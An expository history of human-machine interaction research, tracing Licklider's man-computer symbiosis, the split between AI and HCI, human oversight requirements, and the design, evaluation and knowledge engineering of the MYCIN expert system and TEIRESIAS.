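# From expert systems to learning machines: a history of human-machine interaction research and its lessons for human oversight

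## Two research traditions and the terms they share

Human-machine interaction research is the study of how people operate, consult, supervise and correct machines that do part of their work. Its subject has changed with the machines. In the 1970s and 1980s, much of the discussion of machine intelligence concerned expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to individual cases in the form of explicit rules or facts. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, is the standard example. Learned systems came later. Their behaviour comes mainly from training on examples, on feedback or on their own play, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Some of these systems now act as well as advise. An AI agent uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal that someone gave it.

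Someone usually remains responsible for what a machine does and has to notice when it goes wrong, then correct or stop it. This job is now called human oversight. Most of what researchers know about it comes from two traditions that had little contact for half a century. Researchers in one tried to build machines that think, while those in the other studied the people who use machines. The second tradition has two branches, human factors and human-computer interaction, which newcomers can easily confuse.

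### Three fields

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the older tradition. *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), defines it as both the science of how people interact with the other elements of a system and the profession that applies this science to design, to improve human well-being and the performance of the whole system. *A Moving Target* (Grudin, 2012) traces it to the time-and-motion studies of the early twentieth century and then to the Second World War, when simple flaws in aircraft controls and escape hatches led to lost aircraft and thousands of casualties. Pilots and assembly-line workers had no say in which machine they used, and if it was hard to learn, they were trained. So researchers tried to shorten the training and, more importantly, to make trained people faster and more reliable.

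Human-computer interaction (HCI) developed around people who used computers by choice. InformIT's *The Evolution of Human-Computer Interaction* describes it as the study and practice of usability, with technology that people "will want to use" as the first aim. At first these users were mostly programmers, but home computers and PCs later made use by choice common. Some writers use "HCI" for all research on people and computers, including human factors. The narrower sense, research on people who use computers by choice, distinguishes HCI from human factors.

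Artificial intelligence (AI) is the tradition concerned with building machines. John McCarthy, the mathematician whose call for a 1956 workshop introduced the term, said the founders wanted to get away from studying human behaviour and treat the computer as a tool for solving certain classes of problems (quoted in Grudin, 2009, *AI and HCI*). By his account, only two of the participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, studied human behaviour at all.

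### Licklider's temporary partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close working partnership between a person and a computer, at a time when using a computer meant handing over a problem and waiting. To show why waiting was inadequate, he described a commander in battle who formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate an answer, but by then the battle is over, and the twenty feet of printed results only suggest a tactic that needs further study.

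Licklider's evidence for the proposal came only from his own work, and he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept track of what he did in the hours he counted as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or showing an assistant how to plot them. When he compared six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he took several hours to convert the data to a common measure and then a few seconds to see the answer. He also found that, to an embarrassing extent, he had chosen problems for their clerical convenience.

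Licklider therefore proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It could also evaluate suggested courses of action where there was a statistical basis, and attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but he gave it "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

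Licklider also left people to handle very improbable situations and gaps in the program. Each such situation is unlikely, but he warned that their combined probability is often far too large to neglect. This assignment is sensible, but it gives people the strangest cases and little practice at them, a problem he did not pursue. He did see a related problem in some large information and control systems, where engineers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left the operators with whatever proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis, because the people in them were there more to help than to be helped.

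Licklider saw the partnership as an interim arrangement. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered their own, and he saw no point in arguing with AI enthusiasts about the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also qualified his statement that people would set the goals with "at least in the early years". AI research was in a slump in 1980, and the interim period continued past that date.

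Licklider also wrote that instructions to a computer specify a course, with every step in order, whereas instructions to a person specify a goal and a way of knowing when it is reached. He wanted computers to accept goals too, either through programs that worked out their own procedures or, sooner, through ready-made routines that an operator could call up by name. People now give AI agents goals, which saves them from writing out the steps but also means they start the machine without a list of steps that they wrote and understood.

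### Why AI and HCI stayed apart

In 1962 Licklider became director of the office that funded computing research at ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. AI received most of the benefit, although he might have been expected to use the position to bring the two traditions together. Grudin puts the funding of one programme, Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at $14 million for 1963 and over $20 million a year by the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars. He finds it ironic that Licklider, a psychologist who doubted that thinking machines were close, did so much to fund researchers who were sure they were.

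Grudin wanted to know why two fields that both dealt with computing and intelligent behaviour, and both claimed Newell and Simon as founders, had so little to do with each other. He attributes this mostly to money and time. AI researchers aimed to build a rival to human intelligence, and governments, their main sponsors, could wait years for it. HCI researchers worked on programs that were about to reach a mass market, got support from the companies that made them, and wanted results soon. AI needed mainframes or costly workstations, while HCI concerned machines that many people could afford. The two fields' expectations also clashed, because if computers would soon understand speech, as AI researchers kept announcing, then work on menus and screen layouts was a waste of effort.

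HCI and AI competed for the same funds and students, and according to Grudin, HCI did well when AI did badly. British funding for AI nearly disappeared after a hostile official report in 1973, and ARPA ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975. HCI laboratories then formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere. AI funding recovered after Japan launched its "Fifth Generation" programme in 1981, and by 1988 the annual budget of the US Strategic Computing Initiative had reached $400 million in 2009 dollars. AI then slumped again. AAAI, the main American AI conference, drew 4,000 to 5,000 people a year from 1986 to 1988, but fewer than 2,000 in 1991. In the same decade, many computer science departments added HCI to their core courses.

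Whether people chose to use a system also kept the fields apart. Few people chose to use the AI products of the 1980s. Governments were the largest customers, and the typical user's job required it. So when the US and British governments wanted to know why the products were not catching on, they paid for human factors studies of speech systems, expert systems and knowledge engineering, which means getting knowledge from experts and writing it in a form a program can use. Human factors researchers usually trained their subjects, ran a controlled experiment and looked for small but statistically significant effects. HCI researchers, who designed for the first-time user, let a few people try a program and looked for large effects. It seems, then, that HCI researchers were best placed to notice whether an untrained person could cope with an intelligent program, but they rarely studied one.

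Grudin calls his article a social history, about the forces acting on researchers rather than the development of their ideas. He says such history is more a matter of adopting a perspective than of being right or wrong. He also took part in the events as an HCI researcher who had spent years inside AI groups. His own dates do not perfectly fit the seesaw between the two fields. The HCI society SIGCHI held its first conference in 1983, and the success of the Macintosh brought computer scientists into HCI from 1985, both while AI was booming. Cheap computers with graphical screens would probably have made HCI grow whatever happened to AI budgets. The claim that the fields had different sponsors, deadlines and users is better supported than the claim that one benefited from the other's failures.

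### The automation researchers

Grudin's 2009 history is about the SIGCHI community and leaves out most of human factors. Janssen, Donker and colleagues reviewed research on people and automation in *History and future of human-automation interaction* (2019). They searched fifty years of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* and its predecessor for articles with "automation", "automated" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 218 among 3,249 articles.

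The early articles mostly concern narrow, self-contained uses, such as psychological tests on a computer and methods for getting knowledge from experts. Work on settings where a late or wrong response can be disastrous, such as power plants and cockpits, appeared in every decade but especially in the 1990s and early 2000s. From the 1990s, researchers gradually turned towards systems that act in a changing environment, including robots and cars, and towards users without professional training. A partly automated car combines all of these conditions, since it can kill, its surroundings are unpredictable, and its supervisor is an owner who may have no professional training. Neither branch had been set up for that case, because human factors researchers could usually assume that users were trained and HCI researchers could usually assume that mistakes would do little harm.

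Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search catches irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones, that they sorted the themes by reading titles and abstracts, and that a single journal cannot represent a whole field. The counts may also overstate any loss of interest in automation. Articles on the topic fell from 82 in the 1980s to 37 in the 1990s, but some of the missing papers probably went to *Knowledge Acquisition*, which Grudin mentions was spun off from the journal in 1989.

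### Four questions to ask of any system

Machines as different as an expert system and an AI agent are easier to compare by asking four questions than by looking at what they can do: how does knowledge get into the system, can a person read it once it is there, who can correct it, and who acts on the result?

In the computers Licklider knew, a programmer wrote the knowledge in as a procedure that another programmer could read. If a case came up that nobody had foreseen, the whole process halted until someone extended the program. This was inconvenient, but the user learned at once that the machine had reached its limit. A person decided what to do with any output.

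Expert systems kept knowledge in written form, as separate rules, so a specialist who could not program might be able to read the rules and object to one. A learned system holds its knowledge in numerical settings adjusted during training, and even its makers cannot simply read that knowledge from the settings. Correcting the system usually takes new examples or retraining, so the person who notices a fault often cannot repair it. The system also does not reliably stop when given an unfamiliar case, and tends to return an answer that looks like all its others.

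The last question applies to every generation of program. Any kind of program can be limited to giving advice. In supervisory control, a person sets the goals and watches while a machine carries out the task. Engineers were building such systems long before machine learning. An AI agent may act unattended or stop to ask for permission.

### What an overseer needs

Human oversight means people monitoring, judging, correcting and stopping an automated system, with the authority to do so. Researchers define its scope differently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does, and excludes engineering decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the developer who watches a system's results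 over weeks and retrains it, and the compliance officer who can demand the retraining. The broader definition suits a history better because people did much of the correcting between uses, for both expert systems and learned systems.

On either view, an overseer must be able to see what is happening, judge it and intervene in time. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital tool that examines head scans, marks suspect regions and scores the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist who oversees it first needs signs that something may be wrong: the scan itself, the score, perhaps a warning that this patient is unlike those in the training data. These signs may be absent, late, scattered over several systems, or displayed in a form that nobody notices.

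Judging is harder to provide for. Gaube and colleagues treat it as signal detection, a model from the psychology of perception in which an observer gathers uncertain evidence until there is enough to justify a response. The less evidence a radiologist needs before she overrules the tool, the more of its errors she will catch, but the more correct results she will also overturn. How much evidence she requires depends partly on how serious mistakes seem to her and how burdensome it seems to intervene. A hospital that rewards quick acceptance of the tool's output changes that requirement, whether or not it intends to.

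The radiologist must also be able to act. Sterz and colleagues insist that someone who can only watch is not an effective overseer, nor is someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a working stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. The radiologist can change the report, but she has to do so before a colleague acts on it. The time between the first usable sign of a problem and the harm must be longer than the time it takes to notice, decide and act. Licklider's commander had a working computer and full authority over his troops, but he failed because he did not have enough time.

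Sterz and colleagues add two conditions that concern the person more than the equipment. Overseers must have control of themselves, including their attention, and they must want to reduce the risk. A person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles where nothing ever happens may have every display and switch she needs and still be unable to stop her mind from wandering. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so an organisation that appoints an overseer without them cannot justifiably hold that person responsible for harm that follows. Gaube and colleagues call the same arrangement an illusion of control.

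Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for what an overseer should achieve. The least demanding is taking over when the machine fails. The next is detecting its errors while it appears to be working. The most demanding is that person and machine together do better than either would alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

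European law has adopted much of this vocabulary. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it does not flag, despite other available evidence. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no figure for how quickly an overseer must be able to do any of this.

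## How an expert system stored knowledge and reasoned with it

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and then for meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Doctors often have to choose a drug for either condition before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they rely on partial evidence such as the patient's age, any recent surgery and how the bacteria look under a microscope.

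In his foreword to *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), Newell called MYCIN the granddaddy of expert systems, though MYCIN's own laboratory gave that title to DENDRAL, an older program that identified chemical structures. Most of the detailed evidence about MYCIN comes from this book, and so from the people who built the program. They had an interest in its success, but they also described its faults at length.

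### Rules and the program that applied them

Van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives a typical rule. In plain English:

> If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is some evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

Gram-negative is one result of a standard staining test, and anaerobic organisms grow without oxygen. The 0.6 is how strongly the expert thought these signs pointed to the conclusion. The computer stored the rule as a few lines of LISP, a programming language common in AI. It could translate the rule into English automatically because nearly all the rules had the same form. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and eventually about 500.

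The rules made up the knowledge base. A separate consultation program chose which rules to try and which questions to ask, and kept a record of the current patient. Unlike the programmers of Licklider's day, MYCIN's experts could supply a rule without saying when the program should use it, because the order of the rules did not affect the advice. When someone added a rule, the system filed it under the conclusion it supported, and the consultation program could use it in the next case. The group later reused the reasoning part, under the name EMYCIN, to build expert systems in other fields.

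### From the goal back to the questions

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, which means starting from the conclusion it had to reach and working back to the facts it needed. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes the steps. Every consultation began with a single "goal rule": if the patient has an organism that requires treatment, list the drugs that may work against it and choose the best. To apply this rule, the program had to find out whether there was such an organism. It looked up the relevant rules and found one under which an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. The new goal was then to determine whether the disease was significant, and five rules could help with this. Under one of them, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule could establish which part of the body a sample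 came from, so the program asked the doctor.

The program then passed the answer back up the chain. If the doctor did not know, the program ignored the rule and tried the others. If the first condition of a rule proved false, it dropped the rule without asking about the remaining conditions, which avoided many irrelevant questions. It asked for laboratory results first and tried to infer them only if the doctor did not have them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was only a contaminant, it tried the rules first and asked the doctor only if they gave no answer.

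In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The laboratory has not yet identified them, but the doctor can report that they are gram-negative rods. After about fifty questions, the program lists four possible organisms and recommends gentamicin, a single drug that covers all four, at a dose calculated from the patient's weight.

With backward chaining, a doctor who already knew the crucial fact could not volunteer it and had to wait until the program asked. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the 1984 book, the designers knew this was not the best arrangement for users, but chose it largely because a program that asks specific questions has to interpret only one- or two-word answers.

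### Certainty factors

Cohen and Axline, the specialists who supplied the first rules, rarely stated anything as certain. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter, recounts that they said a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion. The designers therefore gave each rule and each fact a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), where 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence is evenly balanced.

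One of Shortliffe's examples is a rule that a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that grows in oxygen belongs to a family called Enterobacteriaceae, with a strength of 0.8. Suppose the program holds the three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. It takes the weakest and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Now suppose that a second rule, after the same kind of calculation, supports the same conclusion with 0.4. The program adds 0.4 of the distance that still separates 0.56 from certainty:

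0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

Two positive results *a* and *b* combine as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). The total does not depend on which rule comes first and cannot exceed 1. The program treated a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as unmet. The designers chose this threshold by trial to avoid pursuing very weak evidence.

At first, the program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. A single contrary rule could therefore make it discard a well-supported conclusion. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but one contrary rule of 0.8 reduced the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. Around 1977 van Melle changed the formula for results of opposite sign to (*a* + *b*) ÷ (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs), which gives about 0.99 in the same case.

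### What the arithmetic assumed

The formula for combining rules treats each rule as independent evidence, so if two rules depend on signs that usually occur together, the program partly counts the same evidence twice. Weak evidence also adds up quickly. For example, seven rules of 0.3 each give 0.92. The designers noticed this but thought it never became a serious problem in their field.

*Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) made explicit the independence assumption behind certainty factors, which their designers had offered as an alternative to probability theory. Adams derived much of the scheme from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, by assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients in general and among those who have, or lack, the disease. This assumption limits the numbers an expert can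 give. In Adams's example, one patient in eleven has a condition. If one sign supports it with a strength of 0.7, a second independent sign can support it with no more than 0.035, because otherwise the implied probability would exceed 1. The designers had not mentioned this limit.

Adams also found that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. For example, a patient may have two conditions at once, and the evidence may raise the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9 and of the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and that of the second is 0.75. This happens because a certainty factor measures the fraction of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and leaves out how likely the condition was to begin with.

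The designers could partly defend certainty factors, because a certainty factor comes close to a probability when there are many candidates and each is unlikely at the start, as with the identity of an organism. But they admitted that they used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start with a probability of at least 0.5. They also admitted that the numbers mixed likelihood with danger. The rule about infected burns, for instance, gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor reading the rule could not tell how much of the number reflected the likelihood of *Pseudomonas* and how much reflected the danger of missing it.

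*Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later argued that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the functions used to combine them. By then the method had spread well beyond Stanford, and the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* describes it as the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Shortliffe himself eventually joined Heckerman in recommending that belief networks replace certainty factors. Belief networks represent how facts depend on one another and follow probability theory.

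MYCIN gave good advice despite its faulty arithmetic. Adams thought this was because its chains of reasoning were too short and its hypotheses too simple for the faults to matter much. In 1979 two members of the group, Clancey and Cooper, tested this by rerunning ten meningitis cases with the strength of every rule rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only four values (0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1), the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases but the treatment changed in only one. With three values (0, 0.5 and 1), the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often works against several organisms, so an error in the diagnosis frequently had no effect on the prescription. The group concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers. Ten cases is a small sample, and the finding may not apply in fields where each diagnosis needs its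 own treatment.

### The blinded evaluation of 1979

The group had already tested MYCIN's advice on bacteraemia twice, and both times specialists approved of about 75 per cent of it, short of the 90 per cent the designers had hoped for. But the designers did not know how well a human specialist would score, and the evaluators knew they were judging a computer. Some evaluators objected that a machine could not tell how sick a patient was, which was an objection to computers in medicine more than to a particular prescription.

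For the third test, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, concealed the source of each prescription from the evaluators. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital and wrote a summary of each. The researchers ran MYCIN on the summaries and gave the same summaries to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They counted the treatment the patient had actually received as a ninth human prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, saw the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and a uniform format. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable.

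| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
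| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65 per cent, and the human prescribers ranged from 30 to 62.5 per cent. Its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80. The study's significance test rules out that the evaluators considered all ten prescribers equally good, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. MYCIN tied with the doctors who had treated the patients on the number of cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription. Those doctors tended to give several broad antibiotics at once, and in six of the ten cases they gave two or three when one or none would have been enough.

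The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug too and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. *The Problem of Evaluation*, also in the 1984 book, reports a later analysis by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. Because they accepted a little over half of all prescriptions, random ratings with the same acceptance rate would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time. The evaluators reached no two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. Some contradicted themselves, for example by rating identical treatments of the same patient differently.

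This makes the 65 per cent hard to interpret. No prescriber could have satisfied evaluators who wanted different things, so the other 35 per cent of MYCIN's advice was not necessarily wrong. Disagreement also pushes everyone's score towards the middle, which makes real differences between prescribers harder to detect. Letsinger compared the evaluators' own prescriptions with each other in the same way, where possible. The evaluators averaged 70 per cent, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for meningitis, but poor evidence that it prescribed better.

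Yu and colleagues evaluated only MYCIN's advice. They did not examine whether doctors who consulted the program would prescribe better or recognise when it was wrong. They listed its acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications as open questions.

### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

MYCIN worked, and its designers thought they could have tested it in a clinic with little extra effort. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that they decided against a test because they expected doctors to reject the system, and it does not list the quality of MYCIN's advice among their reasons.

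Studies had shown that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors were satisfied with their choices and saw no need for help. A doctor who wanted MYCIN's advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The program ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour when the machine was busy. Hospital doctors could choose whether to use MYCIN, and its designers expected such delays to put them off.

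Other reasons came from within the group. Axline and Yu were leaving Stanford just when the program needed rules for other infections. It was hard to get funding to add rules to a program that was already large and competent, and the designers had become more interested in building a better system than in installing this one. They did not give legal liability as a reason. Active work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge base badly out of date.

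The group's next medical system, ONCOCIN, gave advice on cancer chemotherapy and went into limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981. It replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in. Using it took five to seven minutes, and doctors could enter the data in any order. This supports the designers' explanation of MYCIN's failure, though ONCOCIN also had an easier task, since written treatment plans already contained most of the knowledge it needed.

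### Tracing a conclusion to its author

The separate rules were easy to read, but reading one did not always show what it would do in combination with others. The group argued about this in 1976, when Yu was writing the meningitis rules. He gave many of them strengths of only 0.05 or 0.1, expecting several small clues to add up to more than the 0.2 threshold. Clancey objected that a rule too weak to count alone was not really an independent piece of knowledge. Yu replied that he had kept the clues separate because they were independent. Another colleague, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming how the rest performed. The group later recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change, because a new rule could spoil previously good advice.

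Even so, an overseer could trace MYCIN's reasoning, because the program recorded which rules it had applied and which answers the doctor had given, and could display both on request. Someone who doubted the advice to give gentamicin could follow it back to the suspected organisms, then to the rules that had suggested them, and finally to a laboratory result the doctor had typed in. The doctor could correct a wrong result during the consultation. Questions about a rule could go to the experts who had provided it. Cohen and Axline had supplied the first rules on bacteraemia, and Yu had written those on meningitis. An expert could defend the rule, or the group could change it without rewriting the program. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes a division of labour in which engineers help experts build a system that other people then consult. A doctor using MYCIN could therefore find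 a faulty rule but depended on the experts to repair it, and two of them were leaving by the end of 1978.

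## How experts' knowledge was put into the machine, and why that was slow

MYCIN's laboratory first learned how hard it is to get knowledge from experts while building DENDRAL, its program for identifying chemical structures. At first the group wrote chemical facts directly into the program's code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, gives the example of a function called WEIGHT, which returned 12 for carbon and covered a few other common elements. The program had to fit into a small memory, so the group included only the facts they expected to need. New test cases often needed others, and each time a programmer had to edit the function. The group therefore moved such facts into tables, where the program could look them up, and adding an element then required only a new entry.

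This made knowledge easier to store, but someone still had to get it from the chemists. In 1970 the group described this work as a bottleneck. "Knowledge acquisition bottleneck" later became the usual name for the finding that getting knowledge from experts into the program limited what expert systems could do.

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's leaders, argued that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from the specialist knowledge it contains, and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. Much of the earlier AI research had looked for a single method that would work in any field. MYCIN's tolerance of coarsely rounded certainty factors fits his claim. If Feigenbaum was right, the bottleneck mattered because better reasoning could not make up for missing knowledge. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, cites him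 as saying that one of the most critical questions about a project was whether an expert was available and willing to spend the time.

### From interviews to rules

Knowledge engineering began with interviews. In *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD*, Stefik and de Kleer (1983) describe how an engineer sat with the expert while he solved sample problems and helped him put into words the knowledge he was using. Together they set the program's scope and wrote a first knowledge base, often as if-then rules. They then gave the program trial tasks, compared its answers with the expert's and revised the rules where the two differed. The engineer and the expert each had to become familiar with the other's field, and a system generally took several person-years to build.

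The early conversations were the hardest. The engineer was close to a novice, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too imprecise for expert problem-solving. The engineer and the expert had to agree on the important concepts and how they were related before they could write useful rules. After that the knowledge base grew quickly, and a long period of testing followed. In the MYCIN project, the expert proposed a rule or a change, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases. If the results on any of these got worse, they discussed why. If not, the expert tried new cases until he found a fault, and they started again. They stopped when a substantial number of cases had run without problems.

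Typing in a rule was comparatively easy. By 1974 the user could write "the organism is a gram negative rod", and the program restated this as separate conditions for stain and shape and asked for approval. In the early years, the group spent much of its time rewriting the program to handle new kinds of knowledge. It also spent considerable time trying to understand how the specialists saw their field as a whole.

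Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, estimated that his system's knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, once he allowed for finding and correcting errors. Buchanan considered MYCIN's rate comparable, since its 450 rules took two years, or about four a week. INTERNIST, an internal medicine program that covered about 500 diseases, took a specialist and several colleagues and students more than ten years to build.

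R1, a program that configured orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, grew faster. Digital's customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique, and someone had to work out which parts were missing and where the 90 or so components should go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote R1, recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he spent several days at Digital in December 1978 and returned with two manuals and an engineer's breakdown of the task. After about three person-months of work, he had a program of 250 rules that could configure simple orders.

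McDermott then gave R1 harder orders and showed the results to Digital's experts. Each objection led to a conversation, which usually produced several rules, one for the fault itself and others for related situations it reminded the expert of. He had guessed that R1 already had about half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, three times as many as before, because the special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

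Even so, R1 was ready for regular use after less than a person-year of work, which comes to more than 14 rules a week. The comparison with Michie's figure is rough, since rules differ in size and difficulty. McDermott had advantages that MYCIN's builders lacked. The manuals already contained much of the knowledge, the engineer had divided the task into parts, and the rules for fitting components together were fairly specific. The bottleneck was probably worst in fields like medicine, where nobody had done this work beforehand.

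### TEIRESIAS and correction at the point of error

Digital's experts could object to R1's output, but they depended on McDermott to turn their objections into rules. Randall Davis, a member of the Stanford group, wanted experts to do this themselves. His *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert trace an error in MYCIN's conclusions to its cause and correct it on the spot.

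In his demonstration, MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely causes of an infection. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other organisms are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*. Under this rule, if an organism has a certain stain, shape and response to oxygen, and its category is unknown, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert accepts the rule but says that MYCIN should have worked out the category, which is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then shows the two rules that might have established this and marks the condition on which each failed. One of them applies only to infections caught in hospital. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied. A rule must therefore be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts him to enter it.

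The expert types a rule in English: if the patient has primary bacteraemia and the sample comes from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misreads the two conditions as four, and the expert corrects them with a simple editor. TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with a "rule model", a statistical summary of six existing rules on the same subject. The rules that mention the sample site and the type of infection usually also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offers to add this condition and fills in the digestive tract, the answer on record for this patient. The expert accepts this suggestion but rejects another.

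TEIRESIAS then prompts the expert to explain why he added the rule, and stores his answer with his name, the date and the case. Davis included this step because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense. When the program reruns the consultation, all three errors are gone, because the new rule lets MYCIN establish the category and an existing rule then leads it to the two missing organisms.

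Davis thought the main benefit was that experts had a better question to answer. An expert who is asked what information a program needs about a patient has little idea where to start. If he sees a particular mistake, with the facts and rules behind it, he only has to supply the knowledge the program lacks. TEIRESIAS was an early attempt to let the person who notices a machine's error fix it without a programmer. This was possible because MYCIN kept a record of its reasoning and its rules were short enough for a doctor to judge one at a time.

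The evidence that TEIRESIAS worked is thin. Davis had created the error by deleting a rule, and the expert in the transcript is addressed as "Dr. Davis". The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, though the group considered the experiment highly successful and reused much of the program in EMYCIN. Davis acknowledged that adding one rule at a time suits a nearly finished knowledge base and is less useful early on, when whole areas are missing. He also warned that the rule models depend on existing rules being a good guide to new ones, so if the existing rules are wrong, TEIRESIAS may continue "stubbornly down the wrong path".

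Correcting an error in context also risks fitting the new rule too closely to one case. The condition about the digestive tract came from a single patient and may have been too narrow for others. Rerunning that patient's case showed that the new rule fixed the error, but not whether it would make the advice worse for other patients. Davis had considered this problem only briefly.

### Why experts' knowledge was hard to extract

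The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. We can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others, for example, but usually cannot say how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Experts rely on it too, and Buchanan thought specialised expertise includes, almost by definition, unpublished knowledge.

Digital's experts swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the configuration task, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and his group later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules. McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply some knowledge only when they saw from the program's mistakes what was missing.

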